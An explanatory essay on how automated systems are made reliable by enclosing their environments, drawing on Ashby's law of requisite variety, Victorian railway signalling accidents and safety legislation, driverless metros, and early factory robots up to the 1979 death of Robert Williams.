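# Automated decision systems in controlled and open environments

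## What makes an environment controlled or open

An automated decision system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless trains and taxis, factory robots, and programs that buy things on websites. Engineers can make such a system reliable by removing surprises from its surroundings or by making the system able to handle them. For most of the history of automation, they relied on removing surprises.

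A dishwasher works in a controlled environment. Somebody stacks the plates in racks and shuts the door, and the machine then fills, heats, sprays and drains inside a closed box. It never has to find a plate, tell a wine glass from a saucepan or notice a child's hand. A robot at a kitchen sink works in an open environment, where the dishes lie in a heap, there may be a knife under the foam, and people come and go.

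Robots have begun to reach home kitchens, which *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) counts among the places where automation used to struggle. The maker of Taku, a robot in the news in October 2026, claims in ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) that it can load washers, fold towels and chop vegetables. In July 2026, Tau Robotics announced a trial for 1,000 San Francisco households, in which humanoid robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash for $30 an hour, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. For now, people control these robots remotely. Tau keeps the price low to collect video for training later models, since no existing archive records how hard to press on a mop or how best to grip a cup, as MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) explains. Because a person chooses its movements, Tau's humanoid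 is not an automated decision system, unlike a dishwasher.

A controlled environment is one that people have built, fenced or regulated so that only a few known situations can occur, such as the inside of a dishwasher. The kitchen around the dishwasher is an open environment, where unlisted situations can also occur and people can act without anyone having admitted them. Most places fall somewhere in between, and they can be controlled in some respects but open in others.

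| Surroundings | Who may enter | What may vary | How fast conditions change | Is anyone hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside of a dishwasher | Nobody, while the door is shut | How dirty the dishes are and how the owner stacked them | Hardly at all | No |
| Motorway | Motor vehicles only | Traffic, weather, roadworks, debris | Traffic in seconds, the road itself over months | Rarely |
| City street | Anyone | Nearly everything | Seconds | Sometimes |
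| Electronic stock exchange | Approved members | Prices and quantities, in a fixed format | Fractions of a second | Yes, mostly within the rules |
| Public web | Anyone who can publish a page | Any text, image or code | Without notice | Yes |

*Causality in the human niche* (2025) points out that closed systems can be complex too, but only open-ended ones allow true novelty. Chess has more possible positions than anyone could write down, and an opponent who wants to win. Still, every legal move follows from a page of rules, so no piece can move in a way the programmer didn't know about. The sink is much simpler than a chessboard in most ways, but things can happen there that the programmer didn't anticipate.

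A learned system gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules that someone wrote out. Traditional engineers wrote out what their machines would do and could check the machines against what they had written. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026) credits learning with enabling machines to reliably recognise a pedestrian on a crowded street, which they had been unable to do for decades.

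A learned system can operate in an open environment while working as if it were in a controlled one, because ordinary training gives it a fixed list of classes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this the closed set assumption, under which the training and testing data contain certain classes of thing and no other classes exist. If a model trained only on pictures of cats and dogs has to choose between the two, it will label a fox as one of them. Without the assumption, the model must also recognise when an object belongs to no class it knows, and the number of unknown classes has no limit. In the setting described by *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025), the system must also sort the unfamiliar objects into new classes and learn them. Distribution shift is the engineering term for the difference between the situations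 in a system's training or testing and those it meets in use.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described the choice between the two strategies mathematically, as a game. One of a known number of disturbances occurs. The regulator, the part of the system that has to keep things in order, sees which disturbance it is and picks a response. A table gives the outcome for each pair of disturbance and response. To keep the game from being too easy, Ashby added the condition that giving the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes.

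Here is such a table for 12 disturbances and 4 responses. The letters stand for outcomes, and bold type marks the regulator's best choices.

| Disturbance | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | b | c | d |
| 2 | b | c | d | **a** |
| 3 | c | d | **a** | b |
| 4 | d | **a** | b | c |
| 5 | **e** | f | g | h |
| 6 | f | g | h | **e** |
| 7 | g | h | **e** | f |
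| 8 | h | **e** | f | g |
| 9 | **i** | j | k | l |
| 10 | j | k | l | **i** |
| 11 | k | l | **i** | j |
| 12 | l | **i** | j | k |

A regulator that always gives response A allows all twelve outcomes. One that follows the bold letters allows only three: a, e and i. No table of this size that meets Ashby's condition allows fewer. Each response can produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so four responses can produce it for at most four disturbances, and two outcomes would cover only eight of the twelve. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, here 12/4 = 3. This is the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities.

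Suppose now that only outcome a is acceptable. The regulator then fails against eight of the twelve disturbances. The designer can add responses, but needs at least twelve in all to hold the outcome steady against twelve disturbances. Alternatively, the designer can build a wall that keeps out disturbances 5 to 12, so that the four existing responses are enough. Ashby was thinking of animals and people as much as machines. A tortoise has a shell, while a fencer wears no armour and has to parry every thrust.

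An entry in the online Principia Cybernetica, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, puts both strategies into a single formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the outcomes, disturbances and responses, and K is the variety that passive buffering, such as a shell or a wall, absorbs. Variety here is a logarithm, so division becomes subtraction. Twelve disturbances are about 3.58 bits and four responses are 2 bits, which leaves a minimum of about 1.58 bits, or three outcomes. A wall that cuts the twelve disturbances to four has a K of about 1.58 bits and lowers the minimum to zero bits, or one outcome.

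The law sets a lower limit on the number of outcomes but doesn't guarantee that a regulator can reach it. If the wall in the example kept out the wrong eight disturbances and left numbers 1, 2, 5 and 9, there would still be three outcomes. The regulator also has to identify the disturbance correctly before it responds. If it mistakes disturbance 2 for disturbance 3, it picks response C and gets outcome d. Finally, the calculation requires a table with a known number of rows, and in an open environment nobody knows that number. A designer can then use the law to decide which direction to take, but not to calculate how many responses are enough.

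Ashby's condition also excludes a single response that ends well whatever has happened, which engineers badly want. For example, stopping a train is the right response to a cow on the line, a fallen tree or a broken rail, so the designer does not need a separate response for each.

### Enveloping and its price

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, called the strategy of removing disturbances "enveloping", by which he meant reshaping surroundings to suit a machine's limited abilities. He took the word from robotics, where an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Buyers used to get the envelope with the machine, as they do with a dishwasher, or factory owners built it into industrial buildings. Floridi argued that enveloping had since spread almost everywhere. He wrote that drones and driverless vehicles were having less trouble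 getting around because the places they moved through had come to suit them, not because truly intelligent machines had arrived.

Sifakis, fifteen years later, gives much more of the credit to better perception. If Floridi is right, a vehicle's good record in one well-prepared city is weak evidence of how it will do in another, because the city's preparation partly explains the record.

Enveloping also doesn't change participants' motives. Floridi's *Enveloping the World* lists financial markets among the highly enveloped environments, where all the relevant data are machine-readable and programs may decide and act in fractions of a second. A fixed order format keeps out malformed orders, but not a trader who has worked out how someone else's program will react.

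Floridi warned that technologies might "constrain us to adjust to them" because adjusting is the best or sometimes the only way to make things work. People buy plates that fit the dishwasher rack and give up wooden chopping boards without minding much. MarketWatch's reporter made bigger adjustments before Tau's camera-carrying robots arrived, putting away the mail and taping printer paper over photographs. Floridi thought that if people noticed enveloping as it happened, they could refuse the worst distortions and knowingly put up with others, for instance while waiting for a better design. He did not conclude that they should stop enveloping.

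Enclosure also has more obvious drawbacks. It takes up land that could be used for other things. A machine that depends on its surroundings can only do the work they allow, so they have to be rebuilt for new work. Enclosure also keeps out people who used to cross the land or work on it, and they may not benefit from the machine. It is therefore most worthwhile where a machine does the same job in the same place many times.

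### The five classical assumptions

What the owner of an enclosure gets for the money is a set of assumptions that safety engineers can safely make. The methods of classical automation rest on five:

1. Designers can list the situations that will occur. They can then decide in advance what the system should do in each, and test it.
2. Parts fail at random, independently of one another and at known rates. Engineers can therefore calculate how often the whole system will fail.
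3. Nobody tries to cause failure. Faults come from wear, weather and honest mistakes.
4. Stopping is safe. A system in trouble can halt and wait, and fail-safe equipment, such as a signal that shows "stop" when its wire breaks, makes it do so.
5. A person can take over. When the machine reaches its limits, somebody competent is close by and has time to act.

A good fence helps meet most of the conditions listed. It keeps out unexpected stray animals and vandals, and it makes stopping safe because there is nobody behind to run into or block. Removing the fence puts all of these in doubt.

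The first assumption is built into ordinary software testing, which, according to *Software Testing Beyond Closed Worlds* (2026), presupposes a finite set of inputs and a settled idea of the correct result. The assumption may fail on public roads because of what Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, call a heavy tail, meaning a very large number of hazards that are each very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of hazard and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. It then meets a hazard about every 10,000 miles. A test fleet that drives ten million miles will come across about 950 of the 10,000 kinds. If the engineers fix all of those, the car will still meet an unfixed hazard about every 11,000 miles.

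Reliability calculations depend on the second assumption. Sifakis puts the requirement for safety-critical systems at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in more than 11,000 years of continuous running. Nobody can test a machine for that long, so engineers calculate the failure rate instead. For example, a system might have two controllers, either of which can do the job alone, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, which meets the requirement. But if one failure in a hundred is a common-cause failure, in which a single event such as a flood in their shared cabinet disables both, they fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often.

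An opponent is a person or program that chooses inputs to make the system fail or to profit from its behaviour. Opponents upset estimates of failure risk more than floods do, because someone who finds a weakness that chance would expose once in a million hours can exploit it every day. Safety engineers have tended to leave this problem to security specialists. Even Koopman and Widen, who want to rewrite the basic definitions of safety, mention cybersecurity only in their closing remarks, as a further consideration.

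They are much more pointed about the fourth assumption. A robotaxi that stops because it cannot determine what to do may have avoided a crash, but it may also be blocking a fire engine. The usual definitions largely miss this kind of loss because they focus on harm from dangerous vehicle behaviour, such as a crash.

The fifth assumption often goes unstated. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, grades hazards partly by "controllability", broadly whether the driver or someone else could still prevent the harm. Koopman and Widen note that this is hard to apply to a car with nobody in it. Designers have also tended to rely on the operator to keep a machine within its operational design domain, the stated conditions it is designed for, much as a pilot avoids extreme weather. Without an operator, the machine has to detect for itself that it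 has left those conditions, which Koopman and Widen consider harder than carrying out the stop that should follow.

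## Railways, 1825 to 1968: a track reserved for trains

A vehicle's stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. From 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), a train braking at 0.7 m/s² stops in about 550 metres. A car braking hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², stops in about 55 metres. Both figures exclude the driver's reaction time. Steel wheels grip steel rails much less than tyres grip a road, and a train can't steer around obstacles.

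Victorian trains were worse at stopping. In trials in 1876, an express travelling at 40 to 45 mph needed between 730 and 1,050 metres to stop in good conditions, a deceleration of roughly 0.2 m/s². On a curve, at night or in fog, its driver could see only a fraction of that distance. He could drive at speed only if somebody else knew that the track ahead was empty and could tell him.

Railways began as open systems. When the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825, people still thought of a railway as an improved highway. Users would pay a toll to run their own locomotives and wagons, according to Connor, in *London Underground Signalling*. Few people had the money or the skill to do this, and the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, raised extra capital to run trains itself. A company that owned the trains could decide which of them ran and when, but it still had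 to deal with other people's cattle, carts and children.

### Fences, gates and bridges

Section 10 of the *Railway Regulation Act 1842* required every British railway company to put up and maintain "good and sufficient" fences along its whole line. The stated purpose was public safety.

The *Railways Clauses Consolidation Act 1845* required railway companies to protect neighbouring landowners. Under section 68, companies had to provide posts, rails, hedges, ditches or mounds to protect the adjoining land from trespass and stop its owners' cattle from straying. Gates had to open away from the railway. Companies also had to build enough bridges, arches and passages to replace the routes cut by the line, and new watering places for cattle that could no longer reach their old ones. Landowners could accept money instead of these works. Until a company had built a bridge it owed them, they could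 drive their carts and animals across the rails.

So the same fence served both the farmer and the train, which probably helped to get it built. It also had many openings. Anyone who failed to fasten a gate after passing through faced a fine of up to forty shillings. The safety of an express train could depend on whether a farmhand had remembered to fasten a gate.

Level crossings were the largest openings in the fencing. The *Railway Regulation Act, 1842* (Irish Statute Book) covers gates that companies kept closed as a government committee directed. By the 1870s, electric bells connected to the nearest signal boxes warned gatekeepers in Britain when a train was coming. Still, collisions with road vehicles killed more people in that decade than rear-end collisions between trains, even in Europe, where level crossings were much rarer than in America.

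### From time to space

Trains on a fenced track still had to be kept apart from each other. From the mid-1830s most British railways did this by leaving a set time between trains, as Rail Engineer's *Railway 200* describes. Railway "policemen" stood at intervals along the line and gave hand signals to the drivers. For about five minutes after a train passed, the policeman showed "danger" to any train that followed. He then showed "caution" for a further interval, often another five minutes, before showing "clear".

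The policeman knew when the last train had left, but not where it was. Suppose a coal train left at 10 mph and an express followed ten minutes later at 60 mph, both speeds in use around 1860. The coal train would have a lead of 1.7 miles, and the express would catch it in two minutes, even if everyone followed the rules and nothing broke down. If the coal train broke down, its only protection was a guard running back along the line with a flag. Captain H. W. Tyler, an inspector for the Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways, called the five-minute rule inadequate in an accident report of 1856.

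William Fothergill Cooke, one of the developers of the electric telegraph, had published the alternative in 1842. He proposed dividing the line into sections, or blocks, and allowing only one train into each. Suppose signalmen at A, B and C control two consecutive blocks:

1. A train passes A and enters the block between A and B. The signalman at A sets his signal to danger behind it.
2. The train passes B. The signalman there sets his own signal to danger and telegraphs "line clear" back to A.
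3. Only now may the signalman at A let another train in.

*Block working*, as this became known, replaces what the 1877 handbook *Block Signalling* called "an uncertain and variable interval of time" with a fixed interval of space. It also greatly reduces what the signalman needs to know. Whether the train in the block is slow, broken down, on fire or lying on its side, he keeps the signal at danger.

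From the late 1840s, companies added a "distant" signal, placed far enough before the stop signal for a train to brake and halt at it. A driver could then run at full speed even where he could not see as far as his stopping distance.

Block working spread slowly, and many British lines still kept trains apart by time intervals in 1877. The block system was first put to practical use in 1844, on a single-track line between Norwich and Yarmouth, where every station had an instrument showing the state of all five sections. *Block Signalling* estimates that this arrangement cost about 25 times as much as the single-wire systems available in 1877. Companies also found it hard to teach signalmen to use the instruments. The engineer W. H. Preece dealt with this in 1862 by building instruments that looked and worked like miniature signals and levers. American managers objected to paying for so many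 skilled operators.

### Clayton Tunnel, 1861

The line from London to Brighton mixed the two methods. Near Brighton, trains ran at five-minute intervals, but Clayton Tunnel, a mile and a quarter long, had a telegraph with a signalman at each end. On 25 August 1861, Brighton's station master broke the five-minute rule and sent off three trains in about seven minutes. Tyler investigated, and *1861 Clayton Tunnel*, an adapted transcript of his report, gives the sequence:

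1. An excursion train from Portsmouth passed the signal outside the south end. Its wheels should have turned the signal to danger automatically, but the signal stayed at clear.
2. Killick, the south signalman, didn't correct it in time. A Brighton excursion, about three minutes behind, passed the signal too, so he ran out and waved a red flag.
3. The excursion's driver saw the flag, stopped inside the tunnel and began to back out. Killick didn't know this.
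4. Killick telegraphed to Brown, at the north end, to ask whether the train was out. He meant the Brighton excursion. Brown thought he meant the Portsmouth train and answered yes.
5. Killick waved a white flag at the ordinary London train, which ran into the reversing excursion about 200 yards inside the tunnel.

The collision killed 23 people and injured 176. Brown said the question had reached him only after the crash, but Tyler found Killick's account more convincing.

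The crash is an early case against the assumption that a person can take over when an automatic system fails. The signal nearly always worked, and when it didn't, Killick had very little time to notice, work out where two trains were and act. Tyler had never recommended such signals for general use, because he feared that men who expected them to work by themselves would not be alert when they failed. The railway company argued that better mechanical safeguards would make its men careless. In the early 1870s Tyler accepted that there was some truth in this, but he said experience had shown that the risk was much greater without the equipment, because men who had to take risks every day to do their jobs stopped noticing them.

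Tyler mainly criticized the telegraph. A single needle served both tracks through the tunnel, so the signalmen couldn't leave it pointing to "line blocked" for either track and had to remember which trains were inside. He wanted one needle for each track, pinned in position until the train had come out, and a separate instrument for conversation. Brown could hardly have given the wrong answer if a needle in front of him had shown that the line was blocked. Tyler concluded that the defective system, more than either signalman, had caused the accident, though he noted that it had worked safely for eight or nine years.

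He also recommended space intervals for the open line. The government sent an extract of his report to the railway companies but told the UK Parliament that it did not intend to introduce a bill. It pointed out that there had been fewer accidents in 1861 than in most years since 1851, although passenger numbers had doubled.

### Interlocking

At a junction, movable rails called points send a train one way or the other, and the signals have to agree with them. At first, men worked the points and signals separately and sometimes left the points set for the wrong line. Companies then moved the levers into one signal box to save labour. *Principles of Interlocking* explains that this created new dangers, because a signalman could easily pull the wrong lever in a row of similar ones, and the points might be hundreds of yards away.

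Interlocking joins the levers mechanically so that a signalman cannot put them into a dangerous combination. Take a junction where a branch leaves a single-track main line. Levers 1 and 2 work the signals for trains heading out along the main line and the branch. Levers 3 and 4 work the signals for trains coming in from them. Lever 5 moves the points, which are set for the main line until he pulls it. Five levers with two positions each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, of which the interlocking allows six:

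| Signal lever pulled | Points (lever 5) | Movement allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Main line | None |
| None | Branch | None |
| 1 | Main line | Out along the main line |
| 2 | Branch | Out along the branch |
| 3 | Main line | In from the main line |
| 4 | Branch | In from the branch |

Four rules exclude the other 26 combinations. Pulling lever 1 locks all the others in their normal positions. Pulling lever 2 locks 3 and 4 in their normal positions and 5 in the pulled position. Pulling lever 3 locks 5 in its normal position, and pulling lever 4 locks it in the pulled position. Levers 3 and 4 need no rule about each other, since they require opposite settings of the points. Each lock also works in reverse, so lever 1 will not move if the points are set for the branch.

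After sending a train along the main line, a signalman who wants to send the next one down the branch has to put lever 1 back, which frees lever 5, and then pull lever 5, which frees lever 2. If he tries lever 2 too early, it won't move. In the design James Deakin invented in 1870, each lever moves a notched metal blade, which pushes a wedge sideways out of its notch and into a notch in the blade of a conflicting lever, locking that lever in place.

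Government inspectors could require interlocking at new works well before they could require it everywhere. In 1859 Colonel Yolland refused to approve the arrangements at Willesden Junction until the company had interlocked its points and signals. The machinery is also durable; according to Rail Engineer, a signal box near Warrington still uses its original frame from 1875.

Interlocking is the purest example of a design that assumes every situation can be listed. An engineer can check all 32 combinations of lever positions on paper before anyone cuts metal. But the list covers only the levers. A purely mechanical frame doesn't detect whether a train is standing on the points, or whether a signal moved when its lever did.

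### The track circuit and fail-safe design

William Robinson, an American engineer, wanted passing trains to operate the signals. In 1870 he installed a system at Kinzua, Pennsylvania, in which the wheels struck a lever beside the track. This closed an electric circuit and set the signal to danger, and another lever further along set it back to clear. The system worked well, but Robinson then looked for its weaknesses. His account, reprinted in the American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922), lists several cases in which it would show "all clear" in front of an obstruction.

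His answer, patented in 1872, was to run the current through the rails. He insulated a section of track, about a mile long, from its neighbours. A battery at one end connected to both rails, as did an electromagnetic switch, or relay, at the other. While current flowed through the relay, it held the signal at clear. When a train entered, its wheels and axles connected the two rails, and the current took this easier path, bypassing the relay. The relay then released the signal, and a weight pulled it to danger.

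| What happens | Signal under the 1870 system | Signal under the 1872 system |
|---|---|---|
| A train enters past the signal | Danger | Danger |
| The train breaks in two and only the front part leaves | Clear | Danger |
| A wagon rolls in from a siding | Clear | Danger |
| A wire breaks or the battery dies | Clear | Danger |
| The section is empty and everything works | Clear | Clear |

A broken wire in the track circuit produces the same "occupied" signal as a train because the relay drops whenever it loses current. A train's wheels divert the current, and a break interrupts it. Robinson therefore didn't need a separate device to detect faults.

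This is the fail-safe principle, under which a broken part leaves the system in a harmless state, usually stopped. A paper published by the IRSE, the professional body of railway signal engineers, credits Robinson's system with first applying it. Rail Engineer traces it to weighted signal arms, which swung to the danger position if the wire holding them at clear broke. The signal arms came first, but Robinson extended the principle to detecting trains.

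Fail-safe design does not make failures rarer. A dead battery that would have gone unnoticed in the 1870 system stops traffic in the 1872 one. This prevents occasional crashes but causes more frequent delays, which is much better as long as stopping is safe. Fail-safe design also does not protect against every fault. On lines with direct-current electric trains, the current that drove the trains also ran through the rails and could hold a simple relay at clear when it should have dropped. Engineers replaced this relay with one that responded only to alternating current, which an American railway first used in 1903.

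British railways were slow to adopt the track circuit. They first used it in 1886, at one London station, and often fitted it only at high-risk places. Then signalmen forgot about trains standing out of sight at Hawes Junction in 1910 and at Quintinshill in 1915, where 226 people died. Companies began to use track circuits more widely as a reminder, so that signalmen did not have to rely on memory, which had failed the men at Clayton Tunnel.

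### Abbots Ripton, 1876

The Great Northern Railway's main line had block working, interlocking and weighted signals when a blizzard struck on 21 January 1876. Its signals normally stood at clear, with the arm hidden in a slot in the post and a white light at night. Connor quotes the engineer Richard Rapier, who had warned two years earlier that railways had found it was not enough to assume that "absence of signal means safety".

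Snow and ice weighed down the signal arms and the wires that worked them. Signalmen moved their levers to danger, but the arms did not rise far enough, and the white lights that meant clear stayed on. A coal train ran past the station where the signalman meant to hold it and went on to Abbots Ripton. It was backing into a siding there when the express from Edinburgh hit it at 40 to 45 mph. The express driver had seen only white lights. Some minutes later an express from the other direction ran into the wreckage. Thirteen passengers died in the two collisions.

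Several signals in a row failed together because snow from the same blizzard lay on all of them. This common cause violated the assumption that parts fail independently. The counterweights didn't help. They protected against a wire that broke and went slack, but snow pulled the wire tight, as the signalman did to show clear.

A coroner's jury blamed the block system. The official inquiry disagreed, arguing that no method of running a railway can succeed with unreliable signals. I find this argument only partly persuasive.

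The telegraph messages between the signal boxes were correct, but confidence in the block system was also why the express was running at full speed through a storm.

After the inquiry, railways kept signals normally at danger and cleared them only for an approaching train. A signal that froze was now likely to freeze at "stop", and the signalman had more chances to notice that it had stuck. The Great Northern also adopted an arm that pivoted at its middle, so that snow settling on both halves would balance. British railways settled on green for clear in 1898, so a white light from a broken red lens no longer looked like permission to proceed. The inquiry had warned against overdoing such improvements, because extra complication would not always make the line safer.

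### Armagh and the Act of 1889

On 12 June 1889, a Sunday school excursion train carrying about 940 people stalled near the top of a long hill outside Armagh, in Ireland. The crew decided to divide the train, take the front five vehicles to the next station and come back for the other ten.

The driver could brake every carriage, but the brakes stayed on only while the engine maintained a vacuum. Disconnecting the rear carriages released their brakes, so only a hand brake in the last vehicle and some stones under the wheels held them. When the engine started, the front of the train rolled back a foot or so and nudged the rear carriages, which ran away down the hill. The next train had already left Armagh, because the line still separated trains by time and the required twenty minutes had passed. The carriages ran about a mile and a half before they hit it. Eighty people died, and about a third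 of the 260 injured were children.

Stopping a train is safe only if it stays stopped, and at Armagh that depended on brakes that failed when the crew disconnected them. Another kind of brake already existed, in which the vacuum held the brakes off, so a broken or disconnected pipe applied them, much as a broken wire set Robinson's signal to danger. The Board of Trade's inspector concluded that such brakes would in all probability have prevented the disaster. He had told the company much the same thing eleven years earlier, after another collision. Block working, which the company used on only 23 of its 518 miles, would have kept the following train at Armagh but would not have held the carriages on the hill.

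The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on 30 August, less than twelve weeks after the disaster. It allowed the Board of Trade to order any company to adopt block working on its passenger lines, interlock its points and signals, and fit passenger trains with brakes that were "self-applying in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action". Companies could issue new debt to pay for the work. In the 47 years since Cooke's pamphlet, many companies had adopted his system only where heavy traffic forced them to. One member of Parliament still objected that passengers would be safer in the long run if officials left such choices to the people who understood railways best. After the companies complied with the Act, serious accidents from inadequate brakes ceased in Britain.

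### Trains without drivers

By the early twentieth century, a driver on a well-equipped underground line had little left to decide. The signals showed whether the track was free. If he passed a stop signal, a metal arm beside the rail opened a valve on the train, which applied the brakes. He still had to start the train, keep to the speed limit and stop at the right place.

London's Victoria line automated those tasks from its opening in 1968. An operator in the front cab closed the doors and pressed two buttons, and the train drove itself to the next station. The rails carried electrical pulses, and equipment on the train responded to three rates. The fastest allowed full speed, the next allowed 25 mph under power, and the slowest allowed 25 mph with the motors off. If the pulses stopped, the train made an emergency stop. Short lengths of rail near the stations carried further signals that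 set the speed for braking at the platform.

Such a controller could be very simple. It had no camera or map of the city and didn't have to recognise anything. The tunnel kept out weather, cattle and road traffic, the signalling kept other trains away, and the absence of a pulse covered every other fault the designers could detect. The operator dealt with the rest, including people on the platform.

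Engineers now sort urban railways into four grades of automation, according to which jobs remain with staff on the train:

| Grade | Who or what drives | Who handles doors and emergencies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A driver, with automatic protection against passing signals or speeding | The driver | Many conventional metros |
| 2 | The automatic system | A driver in the front cab | Victoria line, 1968 |
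| 3 | The automatic system | An attendant elsewhere on the train | Docklands Light Railway, London, 1987 |
| 4 | The automatic system | The automatic system and a control room | Lille metro, 1983 |

The largest step is from grade 2 to grade 3, where nobody sits at the front watching the track. On an underground line, the platform edge is the main opening left in the enclosure. Lille closed it with a wall of doors that open only when a train is at the platform, and Paris did the same on its Line 14 in 1998. The train can't leave until its own doors and the platform doors have shut, which applies the principle of interlocking to doors instead of points.

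Vancouver's SkyTrain, which opened in 1985, had no barriers along its platform edges and used sensors to detect anything that fell onto the track there. The train stops for a child or a suitcase, so the sensors don't have to distinguish between them. Driverless trains came much later to ordinary main lines, which have miles of fence and public level crossings.

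## Factories, 1910 to 1996: workplaces arranged around machines

Railway companies had to keep cattle and carts off hundreds of miles of track. Factories already had walls and gates, so most surprises came from the work itself. Parts differed in size, lay at odd angles and arrived early or late. Manufacturers removed most of this variation in the first half of the twentieth century, at first to speed up human workers. Machines that could only repeat one movement could then take over some of the jobs.

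A craftsman building a lock used to file each piece until it fitted its neighbours. With interchangeable parts, the designer specifies a size and a tolerance, the amount by which a part may differ from that size, and an inspector checks the parts with a gauge. A gauge for a 10 mm hole might have a 9.98 mm end that must go in and a 10.02 mm end that must not. Any part that passes will fit any matching part, so nobody has to adjust parts during assembly.

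The Ford Motor Company's Highland Park plant, which opened near Detroit in 1910, relied heavily on jigs and fixtures. A fixture holds every workpiece in the same position. A solid block can slide in three directions and turn about three axes, and six points of contact can prevent all of these movements. Three supports under the block fix its height and stop it tipping, two pins along one side fix its sideways position and stop it turning, and one pin at the end fixes its lengthwise position. A clamp then presses the block against all six points. A jig also guides the tool. A drilling jig has hardened steel rings where the holes belong, and the drill can enter only through the rings, so a worker can drill a hundred blocks alike without measuring any.

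Small parts usually arrive jumbled in a box. Since the 1950s, many factories have sorted them with a vibrating bowl, which shakes them up a spiral track along its inner wall. Ledges, gaps and blades along the track knock every wrongly placed part back into the bowl. If one part in eight lies the right way, the bowl has to lift 80 parts a minute to deliver ten, but each part reaches the machine at the end of the track in the same place and orientation.

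Fixed cycle times removed differences in timing. Ford introduced a moving assembly line for the car's chassis in 1913, and the assembly time for each fell from about twelve and a half hours to about an hour and a half. When every station finishes within the same interval, a machine can start on a signal from the machine next to it, without checking whether a part has arrived.

All this equipment suited one product. When Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927, it stopped making cars for about six months while it rebuilt its tools and production lines.

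### A tolerance budget

Suppose a robot with no sensors has to put a 10 mm pin into a hole in a metal block. It moves to a recorded point above the hole and then straight down. The largest pin and the smallest hole leave 0.03 mm of clearance on each side, which is less than the robot's own error. The designer therefore gives the hole a sloping rim 0.5 mm wide and makes the gripper slightly springy, so that a pin landing on the slope slides in. The pin now enters if its centre is within 0.53 mm of the hole's centre. That is the budget, and several errors have to share it:

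| Source of error | Largest error with a fixture (mm) | Largest error without one (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot misses its recorded point | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pin sits off-centre in the gripper | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hole is out of place in the block | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fixture has shifted relative to the robot | 0.10 | – |
| Block does not quite touch the fixture's pins | 0.10 | – |
| Worker puts the block down by eye | – | 5.00 |
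| **Total** | **0.40** | **5.20** |

With the fixture, the pin goes in every time, with 0.13 mm to spare. Without it, if the block is equally likely to lie anywhere within 5 mm of its mark, the pin goes in about one time in 90. Turning the block one degree about a corner 100 mm from the hole also moves the hole by 1.7 mm, more than three times the total allowed error.

The five errors in the fixture column will rarely all reach their maximum in the same direction. Engineers therefore often take the square root of the sum of their squares, here 0.19 mm, which would justify a cheaper fixture. But this works only if the errors are independent. If a hot afternoon makes the robot and the fixture drift in the same direction, those two errors add up.

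### The first industrial robots

An industrial robot was first used in the United States in 1961, according to *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a report by the CDC, the US public health agency. This was the Unimate, a hydraulic arm that lifted hot castings out of a machine at a General Motors plant in New Jersey. A worker programmed it by moving the arm through the job and recording its positions, which the arm then repeated. To give the robot a new job, a worker recorded new positions, whereas a machine built for a single job might need rebuilding.

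Robot makers found buyers where workers were scarce or the work was unpleasant. Kawasaki Robotics' *50th Anniversary*, a company history, attributes the start of Japanese robot production in the late 1960s to serious labour shortages. The CDC estimated that American workplaces had about 6,200 industrial robots by 1982.

Robots could do different tasks, but they still needed everything in its place. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, describes a robot's movements as predictable if the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant. It adds that the movements may still surprise people, because complex programs include some that happen only occasionally. An arm waiting for its next signal can also surprise them, because it looks the same as one that is switched off.

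The arm could also swing quickly through a large space around its base, with no casing to contain it. Early robots could not detect a person in that space and were not programmed to respond to one. Making them recognise people was difficult, so factory owners told people to keep out.

### Robert Williams and Kenji Urada

Robert Williams, 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where an automatic system built by Litton fetched castings from tall storage racks. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he went up to the third level in January 1979 to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. The court dates his death to 26 January, but most other accounts give the 25th.

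Later versions add details that are harder to support. Hale (2024), in *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago*, writes that the system had mistaken Williams for an object it needed to move. Neither of the two appeal rulings mentions this, and a machine without safety mechanisms could hit a worker without mistaking him for an object. The family complained that the one-ton machine had no such mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*.

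Hale also reports that the family's award rose from $10 million to $15 million. A jury awarded $10 million against Litton, but the Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) records that Litton then settled for less. Litton tried to recover the money from Ford, alleging that Ford had broken promises to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout system was on. The Court of Appeals and the Supreme Court both rejected the claim. The Court of Appeals reasoned that a manufacturer is responsible for its own negligence even if the employer has failed to take a promised precaution.

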